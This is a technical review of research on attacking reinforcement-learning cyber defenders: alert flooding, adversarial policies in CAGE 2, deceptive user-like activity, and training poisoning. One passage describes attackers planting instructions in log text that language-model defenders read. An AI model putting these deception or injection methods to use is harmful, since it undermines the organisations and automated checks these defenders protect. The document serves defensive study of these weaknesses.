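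For this reason the center keeps a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections for each two-week staffing period. The time for these comes first from the fifth of the analysts' day that normally goes to reports and training, then from managers and on-call staff. At the start of each hour, the policy observes the backlog b, the hours left in the period, and the remaining reserve. It then chooses a number d of extra inspections, up to 2,400. An analyst who is called in must work at least 15 minutes, enough for 60 inspections, so d is always a multiple of 60.

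The defender's cost in each hour is f(b − d), where

f(z) = 0 if z ≤ 1,175,
f(z) = (z − 1,175) / 3,175 if z lies between 1,175 and 4,350,
f(z) = 1 if z ≥ 4,350.

A backlog of 1,175 alerts means an average wait of one hour, which is normal for this center. A backlog of 4,350 means a wait of four hours, and the operators considered anything longer unacceptable. The developers had trained the policy against random surges in alerts and random staff shortages, and had given it an extra reward for saving some of the reserve.

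### An attacker with the same budget

Shah and colleagues replaced the random surges with a learning attacker that decides each hour how many extra alerts to generate. Its reward is the defender's cost plus a term that encourages saving alerts for later. It has access to the defender's policy and observes the exact backlog and remaining reserve. Training against the fixed policy produces an approximate best response.

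The researchers trained three attackers and simulated 500 two-week periods against each. All three had to send alerts in multiples of 60.

| Extra alerts over two weeks | Daily limit | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 28,800 (equal to the reserve) | 2,057 | Never above 2 hours |
| 28,800 | None | Below 2 hours for 97% of the time, never above 3 |
| 31,680 (10% more) | 2,262 | Above 4 hours for 22% of the time |

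The attacker without a daily limit sent all of its alerts in the first few hours of the period, and the defender still recovered. The recovery surprised Shah and colleagues because the policy had never faced an opponent that planned. The attacker also had better information than a real intruder could expect, which makes the result more convincing.

A 10% increase in the attacker's budget was enough to reverse this result. The defender ran out of reserve before the two weeks ended, and the queue stayed long from then on. The additional 2,880 alerts are about as many as the center normally receives in an hour and a half.

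### Why the budgets matter

To explain these results, Shah and colleagues treated the contest as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is minus the highest hourly cost in the period. They showed that the game has a value, which is the payoff the best defender policy can guarantee on average whatever the attacker does. This guarantee may be very weak because, depending on the two budgets, the value can be close to −1, the worst possible payoff.

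Suppose the attacker sends 2,400 alerts an hour for 14 hours, or 33,600 in total, and the defender has 28,800 reserve inspections, leaving a surplus of 4,800 alerts. With a probability of at least 99.8%, ordinary alerts leave the regular analysts time to inspect at most 590 of these. That leaves 4,210 alerts in the queue, for a loss of about 0.955, so the defender's expected payoff is no better than about −0.95. This limit holds for any defender policy, so better training would not help. The journal version, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2020), extends the formula to other surpluses, and smaller surpluses give weaker conclusions.

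If the attacker's budget is no larger than the reserve, a simple rule protects the defender. Whenever the backlog exceeds a threshold B, the defender spends just enough inspections to bring it back to B. As long as ordinary fluctuations stay below B, only the attacker's alerts can push the backlog above it, so the defender never spends more than the attacker has sent. The expected payoff is then at least

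(1 − f(B)) · (1 − 1/B)^(Nμ/B) − 1,

where N is the 336 hours in the period and μ is the regular staff's 1,920 inspections an hour. (The published theorem has 1 + f(B), but the proof requires a minus sign, and only the minus sign gives the payoff of around −0.3 that the researchers report for B = 1,500.) The proof assumes that the regular staff always work at full strength.

The learned policy did better than this rule against the attacker with an equal budget and no daily limit. With B set to a two-hour wait, the average wait under the rule exceeded three hours in the worst run. Shah and colleagues still consider the rule a serious candidate for deployment, because operators may find a one-line rule easier to trust than a neural network.

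The U.S. Army press release *New discovery robustly screens cyberattacks* (2020) says the research shows that some defender policy is robust against any attacker policy, but it leaves out the condition on budgets. That condition is hard to rely on in practice, because the number of alerts an intruder can provoke in a real network doesn't depend on how many analyst hours a center has in reserve. The center receives about 645,000 ordinary alerts in two weeks, so the attacker's 28,800 would increase the total by only 4.5%. An intruder using an automated scanner could probably trigger more.

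### Thirty alerts at a time

The attackers so far could send alerts only in multiples of 60, a restriction that came from the original model of the center. The defender is bound by this number because it is the minimum length of an analyst's shift. The developers had applied it to the attacker too, although an intruder can set off 30 alerts as easily as 60. Shah and colleagues dropped the restriction and trained a new attacker that could send alerts in multiples of 30.

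In a small invented example, the defender has 600 reserve inspections and the attacker can send 600 alerts. Each round, the attacker sends 30 alerts and the defender calls in an analyst in response, which uses up 60 reserve inspections. Half of those go to the attacker's alerts and the rest to ordinary alerts that the regular staff would have reached anyway, so the regular staff run out of work when a quiet spell comes. After ten rounds, the defender has no reserve left and the attacker still has 300 alerts to send. If the attacker had been limited to batches of 60, both sides would have run out at the same time.

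The waste in the example is complete only because the queue later runs empty. In the simulation the queue was often long, so the attacker probably gained less than two inspections for every alert. Still, with a total budget equal to the reserve and the daily limit of 2,057 alerts, the new attacker exhausted the reserve early and kept the average wait above four hours 12% of the time. With batches of 60 and the same limits, the attacker had never pushed the wait above two hours.

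This failure has a different cause from the one produced by the 10% larger budget. The new attacker had no more alerts than before, and the defender had enough reserve to cope with them. The simple threshold rule withstood the same attack quite well. A more aggressive version of the rule, which cut the backlog to 1,175 whenever it exceeded the threshold, ran out of reserve, as the learned policy had. The learned policy therefore responded too strongly to small increases. Its training had not exposed this problem because no attacker in the simulator could send half a batch.

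Shah and colleagues repaired the policy by adding the new attacker to the training simulator and retraining the defender. They then trained another attacker against the retrained defender, planning to repeat the cycle if it succeeded. It failed, so they stopped after one round. Against attacks in batches of 30, the retrained defender kept the average wait below two hours 95% of the time and below three hours the rest of the time. It had learned to let the backlog grow further before calling for help. In the example, a defender that waits for a second batch of 30 uses 60 inspections on 60 alerts, and the attacker gains nothing.

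The researchers also attacked the retrained policy with smaller batches, down to single alerts, and found no further weakness. They take this as evidence that the policy is robust to any way of generating alerts, but it is good evidence only about batch sizes. Every attacker they tried otherwise worked within the original model, in which all alerts take 15 seconds to inspect. An intruder who found alerts that take a minute to inspect would use up the analysts' time four times as fast, and neither the training nor the tests covered this. Retraining also can't overcome a large enough difference in budgets, because the argument about the 4,800 extra alerts applies to every policy.

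### Choosing which alerts to inspect

Shah and colleagues' defender decides how many alerts the center inspects and treats them all alike. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) studied a defender that has a fixed inspection budget and must choose between types of alert. Tong, Laszka and colleagues also included a learning attacker from the start, whereas Shah and colleagues added one to test a finished policy.

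In each 30-minute period, the attacker chooses from a list of attacks, each with a cost, and must stay within its own budget. An attack succeeds if the defender inspects none of the alerts it causes. If N alerts of one type are waiting, S of them come from the attack, and the defender inspects k at random, the attack escapes with probability

C(N − S, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For an attack that causes several types of alert, the probabilities multiply.

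Some attacks trigger far more alerts than others. In Tong and colleagues' data, a brute-force attack on passwords causes 1,230 alerts of a type that also produces about 7,200 false alarms per period. A defender that inspects 20 alerts of that type misses the attack about 4% of the time. A denial-of-service attack causes 24 alerts of a type with about 4,000 false alarms, and a defender that inspects 100 of them still misses the attack about 55% of the time. If the defender always inspects alert types in the same order, an attacker can choose attacks whose alerts come late in that order. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for a defender that chooses which alerts to inspect partly at random.

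The training method, called double oracle, starts with a small set of simple policies for each side. A linear program finds the best random mixture of each side's policies against the other's. Reinforcement learning then trains a new defender policy against the attacker's mixture and a new attacker policy against the defender's. The method adds the new policies to each side's set, recalculates the mixtures, and repeats the process until neither side can improve noticeably. This took fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments, although the method has no practical guarantee of finishing.

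The attacker in this model knows how many alerts of each type are waiting, which of them its own attacks caused, what the defender inspected in earlier periods, and the probabilities the defender uses to choose which alerts to inspect. It doesn't know what the defender will inspect in the current period. The defender sees only the number of waiting alerts of each type, but is assumed to know the attacker's budget and the cost of each attack.

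Tong and colleagues tested the method on alerts that Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, generated from recorded network traffic. The recordings came from a network with ten ordinary desktops, so the researchers multiplied the false alarms by 100 to represent a larger organization. This produced about 92,000 false alarms per period, while the defender could inspect between 500 and 1,500 alerts. Each defender faced an attacker trained to exploit it. The learned defender lost about half as much as one that divided its inspections equally between alert types. A defender that followed Suricata's own priority ratings did worse than the one that divided its inspections equally.

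In a second test, on credit card fraud, the learned defender's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives, which included two earlier game-theoretic methods. The conference version, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2020), reports one exception, in which one of the earlier methods did 7% better against a simple attacker that always chose the most damaging fraud within its budget. The same method did up to 21% worse when the attacker adapted to it. Preparing for the most capable opponent thus made the learned defender slightly less effective against a naive one.

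Misjudging the attacker's budget also did little harm. When the defender trained for a budget of 120 and the real one was 60 or 180, its losses in the intrusion test were only about 5% higher than if it had known the correct figure. A stronger attacker still caused more damage in Tong and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding about budgets.

These results also depend on what the attacker can do. The recordings contained eight classes of attack, but Tong and colleagues left one out because it set off no alerts in Suricata, so no inspection policy could catch it. The remaining seven each cause a fixed number of alerts, and the attacker has no easy way to add harmless ones. Shah and colleagues' attacker can only add alerts. A real intruder could combine the two approaches. If the intruder first triggered another 4,000 harmless alerts of the type that denial-of-service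 attacks cause, the same 100 inspections would miss the attack about 74% of the time instead of 55%. The defender could move inspections to that type, but only by taking them from other types.

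## Misleading the defender with ordinary-looking activity

Besides flooding a queue with alerts, an intruder can make a compromised machine look busy with normal work. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which concerns defenders that learn on working networks, traces an attack that happens to overlap with normal activity. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's reconnaissance. A backup job opens a remote session to a server while the attacker has one open there, and a web server makes legitimate database queries while the attacker is stealing data. Alerts increase on the affected machines, but each increase has a plausible innocent explanation. An attacker could create the same confusion on purpose by copying files and logging in remotely from compromised machines.

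### Acting on machines the attacker already holds

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), who built the FARLAND framework, consider this kind of deception one of the most concerning threats to a learned defender. They argue that cryptography can protect logs and network data from direct falsification. But it can't protect the defender from an attacker who copies a file to mislead it, because the log records the copy correctly and the defender is wrong only about who made it and why.

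In indirect manipulation of observations, an attacker misleads the defender with activity that looks ordinary. The attacker controls machines through remote administration tools (RATs), programs that carry out its orders with high privileges. A RAT can imitate a user, for example by sending files from one machine to another. It can also replace a machine's real programs with fake ones, so that a genuine user's file transfer fails and the defender sees the failure. The attacker could probably also alter the machine's own logs, so the distinction between direct and indirect manipulation depends on monitoring from outside the machine, which FARLAND's emulated networks provide.

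Research on other learned agents supports the emphasis on real activity. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which tested attacks in robot and car-racing simulators, concludes that changing an agent's environment can be a more realistic risk than altering its observations or actions, because the attacker doesn't have to modify any sensor or controller. It still recommends defending against attacks on observations and actions, since some attackers may have the access these require. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) explains that changes to the environment also have longer-lasting effects, because they carry over into later states, whereas a false observation directly affects only one decision. For example, an account that an intruder locks with repeated failed logins stays locked until someone resets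 it.

The attacker may not need to control the machines that produce the misleading activity. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls overwriting an agent's observations highly impractical and uses neutral third parties for the attack instead. On a company network, an email that prompts fifty employees to log in at once might have a similar effect.

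In its full form, the attack that Molina-Markham and colleagues describe requires two calculations. The attacker first looks for an observation ô that would push the defender's policy π toward actions that benefit the attacker, by maximizing

E[Σₜ γᵗ · r̂ₜ], with the defender's actions drawn from π(a | ô),

where r̂ₜ is the attacker's own reward at step t and γ is the discount. The gradient methods used on image classifiers could help here. The attacker then has to find actions that would make the defender see ô. For this, the researchers propose a probabilistic program, a simulation of the attacker's possible actions and of chance events such as user activity. Given ô, the program estimates which of its runs x could have produced it:

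p(x | ô) ∝ p(ô | x) · p(x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker wants the defender to see three file copies and one failed login (ô) from a machine that a real user is also working on. Because the user may add events, the defender sees exactly this 30% of the time if the attacker copies three files and enters one wrong password, 15% of the time if the attacker copies two files and enters one wrong password, and 5% of the time if the attacker only copies three files. If the program considers these plans equally likely beforehand, their probabilities given ô are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the attacker chooses the first plan.

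*Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses a similar procedure to train agents, computing a misleading observation and then setting the environment to a state that would produce it. This works only if someone can manipulate the relevant features of the environment. A network intruder has much less freedom and may have no action that produces the most misleading observation. Molina-Markham and colleagues left the full implications of their approach to future work, and their experiment used a much simpler deception.

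Some newer defense systems use language models to read logs, which lets an attacker influence the words as well as the counts that a defender sees. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever requests a file from a cloud service chooses part of the text in the resulting log entry. An accurate log therefore passes the attacker's text to the model, and that text may contain instructions. Decoys that accept uploads make this easier, because attackers can expect a defender to read whatever they upload.

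*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that run networks and other computer systems, recommends comparing independent signals to detect misleading data. It names one direct test of such manipulation, AIOpsDoom, and draws much of its other evidence from general tool-using agents. Comparing signals should help when one source is false. It would do little against a real file copy, because the sender's log, the receiver's log and the traffic counts at the switch would all agree.

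### The FARLAND experiment

Molina-Markham and colleagues tested deception on a network of ten machines. The attacker's goal was to find and steal a sensitive file. It followed a planning program based on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalog of techniques that real intruders use. It started with little information about the network and none about its defenses, and it recorded the open ports, services and passwords it discovered. It could not take over the switches or the central controller.

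On each turn, the defender chose a machine and either isolated it, moved it to an existing honey network, or moved it to a new one. A honey network consists of fake machines, and an attacker that steals a fake file there believes it has succeeded. The reward favored trapping the attacker in a honey network over isolating it, and penalized the defender for isolating or moving machines that were not misbehaving. An episode ended when the attacker stole a real or fake file, or after 100 steps.

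The defender observed counts of file copies, web requests, messages, remote logins, scans, failed transfers, failed logins and searches through file contents. From these counts, the defender could tell, for example, that a machine had copied six files, but not whether an employee or a RAT had started the copying.

Molina-Markham and colleagues trained defenders with three algorithms and several learning rates, which set the size of each update. APEX-DQN is a version of deep Q-learning in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts a policy directly and limits how far each update can change it. The third algorithm was A3C, which Han and colleagues had also used. Five million training steps amounted to about 120,000 episodes. An episode takes about ten minutes on an emulated ten-machine network, so running that many one after another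 would take more than two years. FARLAND therefore relies on a faster simulation for training.

When the attacker used no deception, all three algorithms produced defenders that let it "win", but some learned to let it win inside a honey network, as the reward encouraged. The average reward approached 1 with APEX-DQN and a learning rate of 0.0001. Other configurations did badly even against this attacker. For example, PPO with a learning rate of 0.01 settled on a policy that let the attacker steal the file most of the time.

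The researchers then changed the attacker by adding only actions that resembled those of normal users. Against this attacker, APEX-DQN with the same configuration failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real file most of the time.

They report this result only for APEX-DQN and show it as learning curves, without a table of losses. The experiment therefore does not measure how much the deception would have hurt PPO or A3C. The poor PPO run also makes the APEX-DQN result harder to interpret, because it shows that an unsuitable learning rate can lead to much the same outcome as deception. The settings that worked against the plain attacker may simply have been wrong for a noisier task.

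Cover activity also slows the attacker. If every second action is cover, a theft that needs 12 actions takes 24, and the defender has twice as many turns to respond. The APEX-DQN defender evidently failed to use that extra time.

### Deception during training and after it

The learning curves from Molina-Markham and colleagues are labeled "poisoned" and show a defender that was still learning while it faced the deceptive attacker. Their text sounds more like a test of a finished policy, because it says they trained the defender against known attacks and then saw its performance fall when they changed the attacker's behavior. *Network Defense is Not a Game* reuses these results and also discusses the two situations together, although deceiving a finished policy and deceiving one that is still learning require different access and different fixes.

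Suppose a compromised machine makes four scans and two file copies in each reporting period, while a clean machine makes no scans and six copies. A defender could learn to isolate any machine that makes more scans than copies, or any machine that scans at all. Both rules work perfectly in training, so training doesn't favor either one. If the defender learns the first rule and its developers then stop training it, the attacker can add six file copies, for a total of eight, and the defender will leave the machine alone despite its four reported scans. The finished policy has a blind spot, because isolating the machine was the better response and the defender had enough information to choose it.

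A defender that was still learning would lose points for this mistake and could switch to isolating every machine that scans. But administrators' health checks might also produce four scans and eight copies. If one machine in ten is compromised and a third of the clean ones are running health checks, three clean machines look the same as each compromised one. Isolating all of them would interrupt three innocent users for every intruder stopped. More training can't improve these odds unless the defender receives better information, such as a schedule of health checks.

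In the FARLAND run, the defender was trained and scored against the same deceptive attacker. It may have failed because the counts contained too little information, or because APEX-DQN didn't find a workable rule. Deception of this kind doesn't always prevent learning. In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) later used tasks of increasing difficulty to train a defender successfully against an attacker that mixed in user-like actions.

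If a defender learned on a live network, an intruder could also poison its training with real activity, without editing any logs. The intruder might scan the network every night for a month and do nothing else. If the defender lost points each time it isolated a machine that caused no harm, it would learn to tolerate scans, and the intruder could then use them to prepare a theft.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes several attacks that poison an agent's training by changing its environment. In one, the attacker develops a strategy with full access to one learning agent, then uses it successfully against agents whose workings it can't see. Another targets federated training, in which several participants improve a shared policy and a few malicious ones can spoil it for everyone. An organization that trains its defender entirely in a simulator is much less exposed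 to these attacks, because the defender meets only the attackers that its developers put there. Any intruder on the protected network can still deceive the defender after training.

### One game or many

*Network Defense is Not a Game* describes network defense as "a collection of games with uncertain and possibly drifting rules". The rules include the attacker's techniques, the services that users need, and the actions open to the defender. These vary between organizations and over time, so a defender that scores well under one set of rules may do poorly under another. Attackers will also learn to target the defender's decision-making, which changes the game in ways its training did not cover. The paper bases its warning about unprotected defenders on this argument, and recommends that developers train and test defenders on a distribution of networks, users and attackers.

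The rules clearly vary. The best evidence that a good score may not carry over comes from Wolk and colleagues' trained CAGE 2 defenders, which all did worse on changed networks. Their overall performance also fell against an unfamiliar attack strategy, even though that strategy was less efficient than those they had trained against. Neither a stronger attacker nor deception can explain that drop.

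Other losses against unfamiliar attackers are harder to interpret. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), every defender's return dropped significantly against a previously unseen attacker trained with reinforcement learning. This attacker tended to take a faster route with fewer observable steps, so it may have done more damage without exploiting any mistake in the defenders' policies.

The FARLAND experiment gives weaker support to the claim about attackers who target the learner, because the researchers designed the deception by hand and the attacker did not calculate which observations would mislead this particular defender. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, since an intruder could copy the method without knowing anything about the defender's policy. One failure by a fully trained defender that had previously done well would be enough to disprove a guarantee, but the learning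 curves show a defender that never learned to cope with the deception. Results for one algorithm and one type of attack on ten machines can't show that learned defenders are vulnerable in general. A larger network might give an intruder more activity to hide in, or give the defender more examples of normal behavior to learn from.

Even a defender trained on a distribution of games can do well on average and still fail against a rare attacker, or one that the developers left out. If the simulator draws a new network and attacker at the start of each episode, that draw is another hidden part of the state, and the distribution amounts to one larger game. *Network Defense is Not a Game* acknowledges that the range of attackers can't be arbitrary, since no one could then train or evaluate a defender. Developers therefore have to choose which attackers to include, and an intruder can behave like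 one they did not choose.

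## An attacker trained against one fixed defender in CAGE 2

Molina-Markham and colleagues designed the attacker's deception by hand. An attacker can instead train an adversarial policy against a copy of the defender, an idea that comes from simulated robot games.

### Adversarial policies in robot games

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues argued that real attackers can rarely edit what a learned agent observes. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but can't edit individual pixels. Their attacker therefore controlled only the body of an opposing robot.

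Other researchers had trained the victim agents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which an agent practices against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. The attacker could sample the victim's actions but had no access to its weights, and it received a reward only at the end of each game. They argue that freezing the victim was realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it.

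In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The adversarial blocker won most games without standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without any contact between them. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed starting position, so the runner could not see what the blocker was doing.

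| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore had no general skill at blocking, and won because seeing its body led the runner's network to choose bad movements. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to win.

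The method worked less well in a sumo game, where a robot loses as soon as it falls. The attacker learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker beat two others only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. The method worked even less well when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers they observe, although the two kinds of body also differ in other ways.

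Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first blocker had originally, this time by tripping the runner. Researchers later found adversarial policies against a strong Go program.

### The defender and the attacker's access

*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, applies the idea to CAGE 2. In its scenario, a company sells a trained defender that customers install on their networks without further training. An attacker has black-box access to this defender but can't edit its observations, and must follow the simulator's rules, such as scanning a machine before trying to break into it.

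Shah and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed alert-inspection policy six years before Meijer's work, so Meijer's claim to the first adversarial policy in a simulation of a complex real-world task, instead of a game, is too broad. But the earlier defender only decided how many alerts to inspect, while Meijer's acts on machines.

Meijer trained the defender with PPO for four million steps against B-line and Meander, with simulated users active throughout. An earlier version used Restore on nearly half its turns, even when the attacker had no root access. A real defender that constantly took servers offline would be of little use, so Meijer raised the penalty for Restore from 1 point to 5.

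The larger penalty makes Restore much less worthwhile on unimportant machines. The defender now needs 50 turns to make up for the penalty of restoring a user machine, up from ten, unless the Restore also stops the attacker from spreading. For an enterprise server, it needs five turns.

The attacker could search a subnet for machines, scan a machine for services, break into a service, escalate to root access, disrupt a machine (Impact), or do nothing. It observed only the machines it had found, its level of access to each, and whether its last action had worked.

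### Teaching the attacker to reach the server

The attacker also learned with PPO, but training it directly against the finished defender did not work. The defender kept countering its moves, and the attacker struggled to learn even which actions were valid. Meijer therefore first trained it for 600,000 steps against a passive defender that only monitored the network. The attacker began to disrupt the operational server between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and by the end of this training it could do so consistently within 25 turns.

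Against the real defender, this attacker never got beyond the first subnet, probably because it had not encountered decoys before. Meijer then trained it against the fixed defender for another two million steps, the equivalent of 20,000 full episodes. That is far too many to run on a live network, so the attack requires a good simulation of the network as well as a copy of the defender, and buying the product would provide only the copy.

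Meijer also found that a zero-sum reward, in which one side gains whatever the other loses, did not produce an effective attacker. Gleave and colleagues had used this kind of reward, and in principle it suits CAGE 2 too, because disrupting the operational server lowers the defender's score far more than anything else the attacker can do. But a learning attacker has to reach that server before it can discover this. Until then, it can earn a steady point per turn by taking one enterprise server and doing nothing else.

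The replacement rewarded the attacker only for gaining new root access and did not penalize it for losing access when the defender evicted it. Meijer left out this penalty to avoid teaching the attacker that whatever it happened to be doing on that turn was a mistake.

With this reward, the attacker often got stuck in a loop. It broke into a machine and gained root access, the defender used Restore, and the attacker broke in again and collected another reward for access that counted as new. If this loop repeats every two turns on an enterprise server, the defender loses 6 points each time, 5 for the Restore under the raised penalty and 1 for the turn with an intruder on the server. Over 90 turns, the defender would lose 270 points without any threat to the operational server.

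Meijer compares this to a denial-of-service attack because the server keeps going offline, which would harm a company that depends on it. The defender might be able to break the loop with Remove, but only if it notices the break-in and responds before the attacker escalates.

Meijer wanted an attacker that disrupts the operational server, so the loop counted as a failure of training. The attacker's discount factor helps explain why it was so attractive. The tuning procedure had set it to 0.9, which means that a reward ten turns away counts for only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its value. If the attacker earns 1 point now and another every two turns, the loop is worth

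1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.3.

Disrupting the operational server ten turns later would be worth only 3.5 at the original reward of 10 points, ignoring smaller rewards along the way. Meijer raised the reward to 25, which makes it worth 8.7. Even this was not enough for the attacker to learn the whole route, so Meijer added 2 points for the first scan of the operational server and a further bonus for the first break-in. (The thesis gives this bonus as 5 points in the text and 3 in a table.)

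A different kind of bonus would have made the loop worthless from the start. Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use potential-based reward shaping to speed up the training of network attackers and defenders. In its standard form, this method adds

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where Φ measures how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 1 while the attacker has root access on a server and 0 otherwise. Gaining access earns 0.9. Losing it one turn later costs 1 point, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the two cancel out. Meijer's reward kept the gain and dropped the loss.

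### Reaching the server and disrupting it

Meijer tested the finished defender over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker. The compromise rate is the share of episodes in which the attacker gained root access to the operational server at least once. The defender wins an episode if the attacker never disrupts that server.

| Attacker | Average return | Compromise rate | Defender's win rate |
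|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker got root access to the operational server in almost every episode but disrupted it in only 40.6% of them. The order of play explains most of the difference. After gaining root access, the attacker needs another turn to use Impact, and the defender moves first on that turn. According to Meijer, the defender often used Restore on the server just as the attacker was about to disrupt it.

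This last line of defense has to work every time, because the attacker can try again. A hypothetical defender that reacted in time to nine attempts out of ten would win only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of episodes if the attacker made five attempts in each.

Lengthening episodes from 100 to 150 steps lowered the defender's win rate from 59.4% to 49.4%. A real intruder has no 100-step limit, so the 59.4% figure overstates the defender's strength. Still, the defender lost less often in the extra 50 steps than a constant rate of loss would predict. It lost about 17% of the episodes it would have won at 100 steps, compared with 41% of all episodes in the first 100 steps, even though the attacker needed some of those steps to reach the server.

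The average return is harder to interpret. The defender's return is 96 points worse against the trained attacker than against B-line, and one disruption in each lost episode would explain only about 4 of those points. The rest must come from repeated disruptions, additional Restores, and time the attacker spent with root access. These returns can't be compared precisely with CAGE 2 leaderboard scores because the thesis doesn't specify whether a Restore subtracts 1 point or 5.

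Ranking the scripted attackers by return is also misleading. The defender lost more points to Meander than to B-line because Meander spreads across many machines and runs up small penalties, but Meander never reached the operational server, while B-line occasionally did. An operator who cares mainly about that server would learn more from the compromise rate than from the CAGE 2 score.

### How the diversion works

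Meijer examined sample episodes to see how the attacker got past a defender that the scripts had little success against. The defender usually responded to root access on a user machine by setting up a decoy on an enterprise server, restoring the user machine, or both. When the attacker held an enterprise server that it needed to reach the operational server, it exploited this response by returning to a user machine it had attacked earlier and escalating its access there again. The defender then dealt with the user machine and left the enterprise server alone for another turn.

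In one example, the attacker has root access on Ent1 and ordinary access on User2. It knows the operational server's address but still has to scan the server and break into it, which takes two turns. If it starts immediately, the defender may cut off the attack by using Restore on Ent1 after the scan.

On turn 1, the attacker instead escalates to root access on User2, a diversion that takes one turn and gains the attacker two. On turn 2, the defender puts a decoy on another enterprise server, and the attacker scans the operational server from Ent1. On turn 3, the defender uses Restore on User2, and the attacker breaks into the operational server. On turn 4, the defender has to use Restore on the operational server or the attacker will disrupt it.

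The defender's response would have made sense against the scripted attackers. Meander takes over the user subnet before moving on. B-line, according to Meijer's list of its rules, returns to a user machine only if it fails to break into its first enterprise server. During training, a newly compromised user machine therefore usually meant that the attacker did not yet have a foothold in the enterprise subnet. The defender had little chance to learn how to respond to an attacker that attacked a user machine while already holding an enterprise server.

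If the defender knew about the intruder on Ent1, restoring User2 instead was clearly a mistake and shows a weakness in its policy. The Restore action carries the same penalty on either host, but using it on Ent1 would have removed an intrusion penalty ten times as large as the one for User2 and blocked the route to the operational server.

The attacker also found more routes than the scripts use. B-line always attacks the operational server through Ent2, the enterprise server that reveals the operational server's address. The trained attacker learned that once it had the address, it could attack from any enterprise server it controlled. An attacker that controls two of them can lose one to a Restore and continue from the other. Having a second route would help against almost any defender, while the diversion depends on this defender's habits.

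Meijer doesn't measure how much each tactic contributed. The evidence for the diversion comes from watching episodes, and Meijer doesn't report how often it occurred or worked. Meijer also found it hard during training to tell whether an apparently pointless action was deceptive or a sign that the attacker hadn't learned enough. About 7% of the finished attacker's actions were invalid, partly because the defender had changed the situation earlier in the same turn.

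The experiment has no equivalent of Gleave and colleagues' blinded runner. Researchers could create one by hiding alerts on user machines from the defender whenever the attacker holds an enterprise server. If the defender then did better, they could attribute at least part of the damage to the diversion. A simpler test would be to prevent the attacker from escalating privileges on user machines it had already attacked. Without such tests, the diversion plausibly explains some of the defender's losses, but the additional routes might account for most of them.

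### A defender of middling strength

Meijer attacked only one defender and reports that it scored close to the 12th-ranked entry in the official CAGE 2 evaluation. Kiely and colleagues report that this entry lost an average of about 22 points against B-line and 26 against Meander over 100 steps. That is much worse than CARDIFF and the later defenders from Le and Stadler. Meijer had avoided tuning the defender for the competition, hoping that a more general one would be harder to exploit.

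A higher-ranked defender would not necessarily resist the attack. In the robot game, the blinded runner did worse against ordinary opponents but far better against the adversarial one, so ordinary performance was a poor guide to robustness. The CAGE 2 entries that use a selector might even be easier to mislead, because an attacker could behave like Meander until the selector had made its choice and then switch to a direct attack. Meijer suggests testing the winning entries but did not do so.

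The comparison also favored the attacker because Meijer tried 100 combinations of training settings for it, while the defender's settings came from an earlier project on a nearly identical task. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the defender was not trained as well as it could have been.

With 1,000 episodes, chance would shift the 59.4% win rate by only about ±3 percentage points. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which can be large. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, trained a leading CAGE 4 defender three times, changing only the random seed, and its average score ranged from about −190 to −317. Another defender trained with Meijer's settings might respond differently to user machines, and the same attacker might do much worse against it. An attacker trained against the new defender could still find another weakness.

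Meijer had good practical reasons for increasing the penalty for Restore, but the increase may also have contributed to the attack's success. Under the original penalty, removing an attacker from an enterprise server makes up for the penalty after one turn. When the penalty is five times as large, the defender has more reason to wait, and an attacker that keeps its enterprise server for a few more turns has time to reach the operational server.

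### Changes and faults in the simulator

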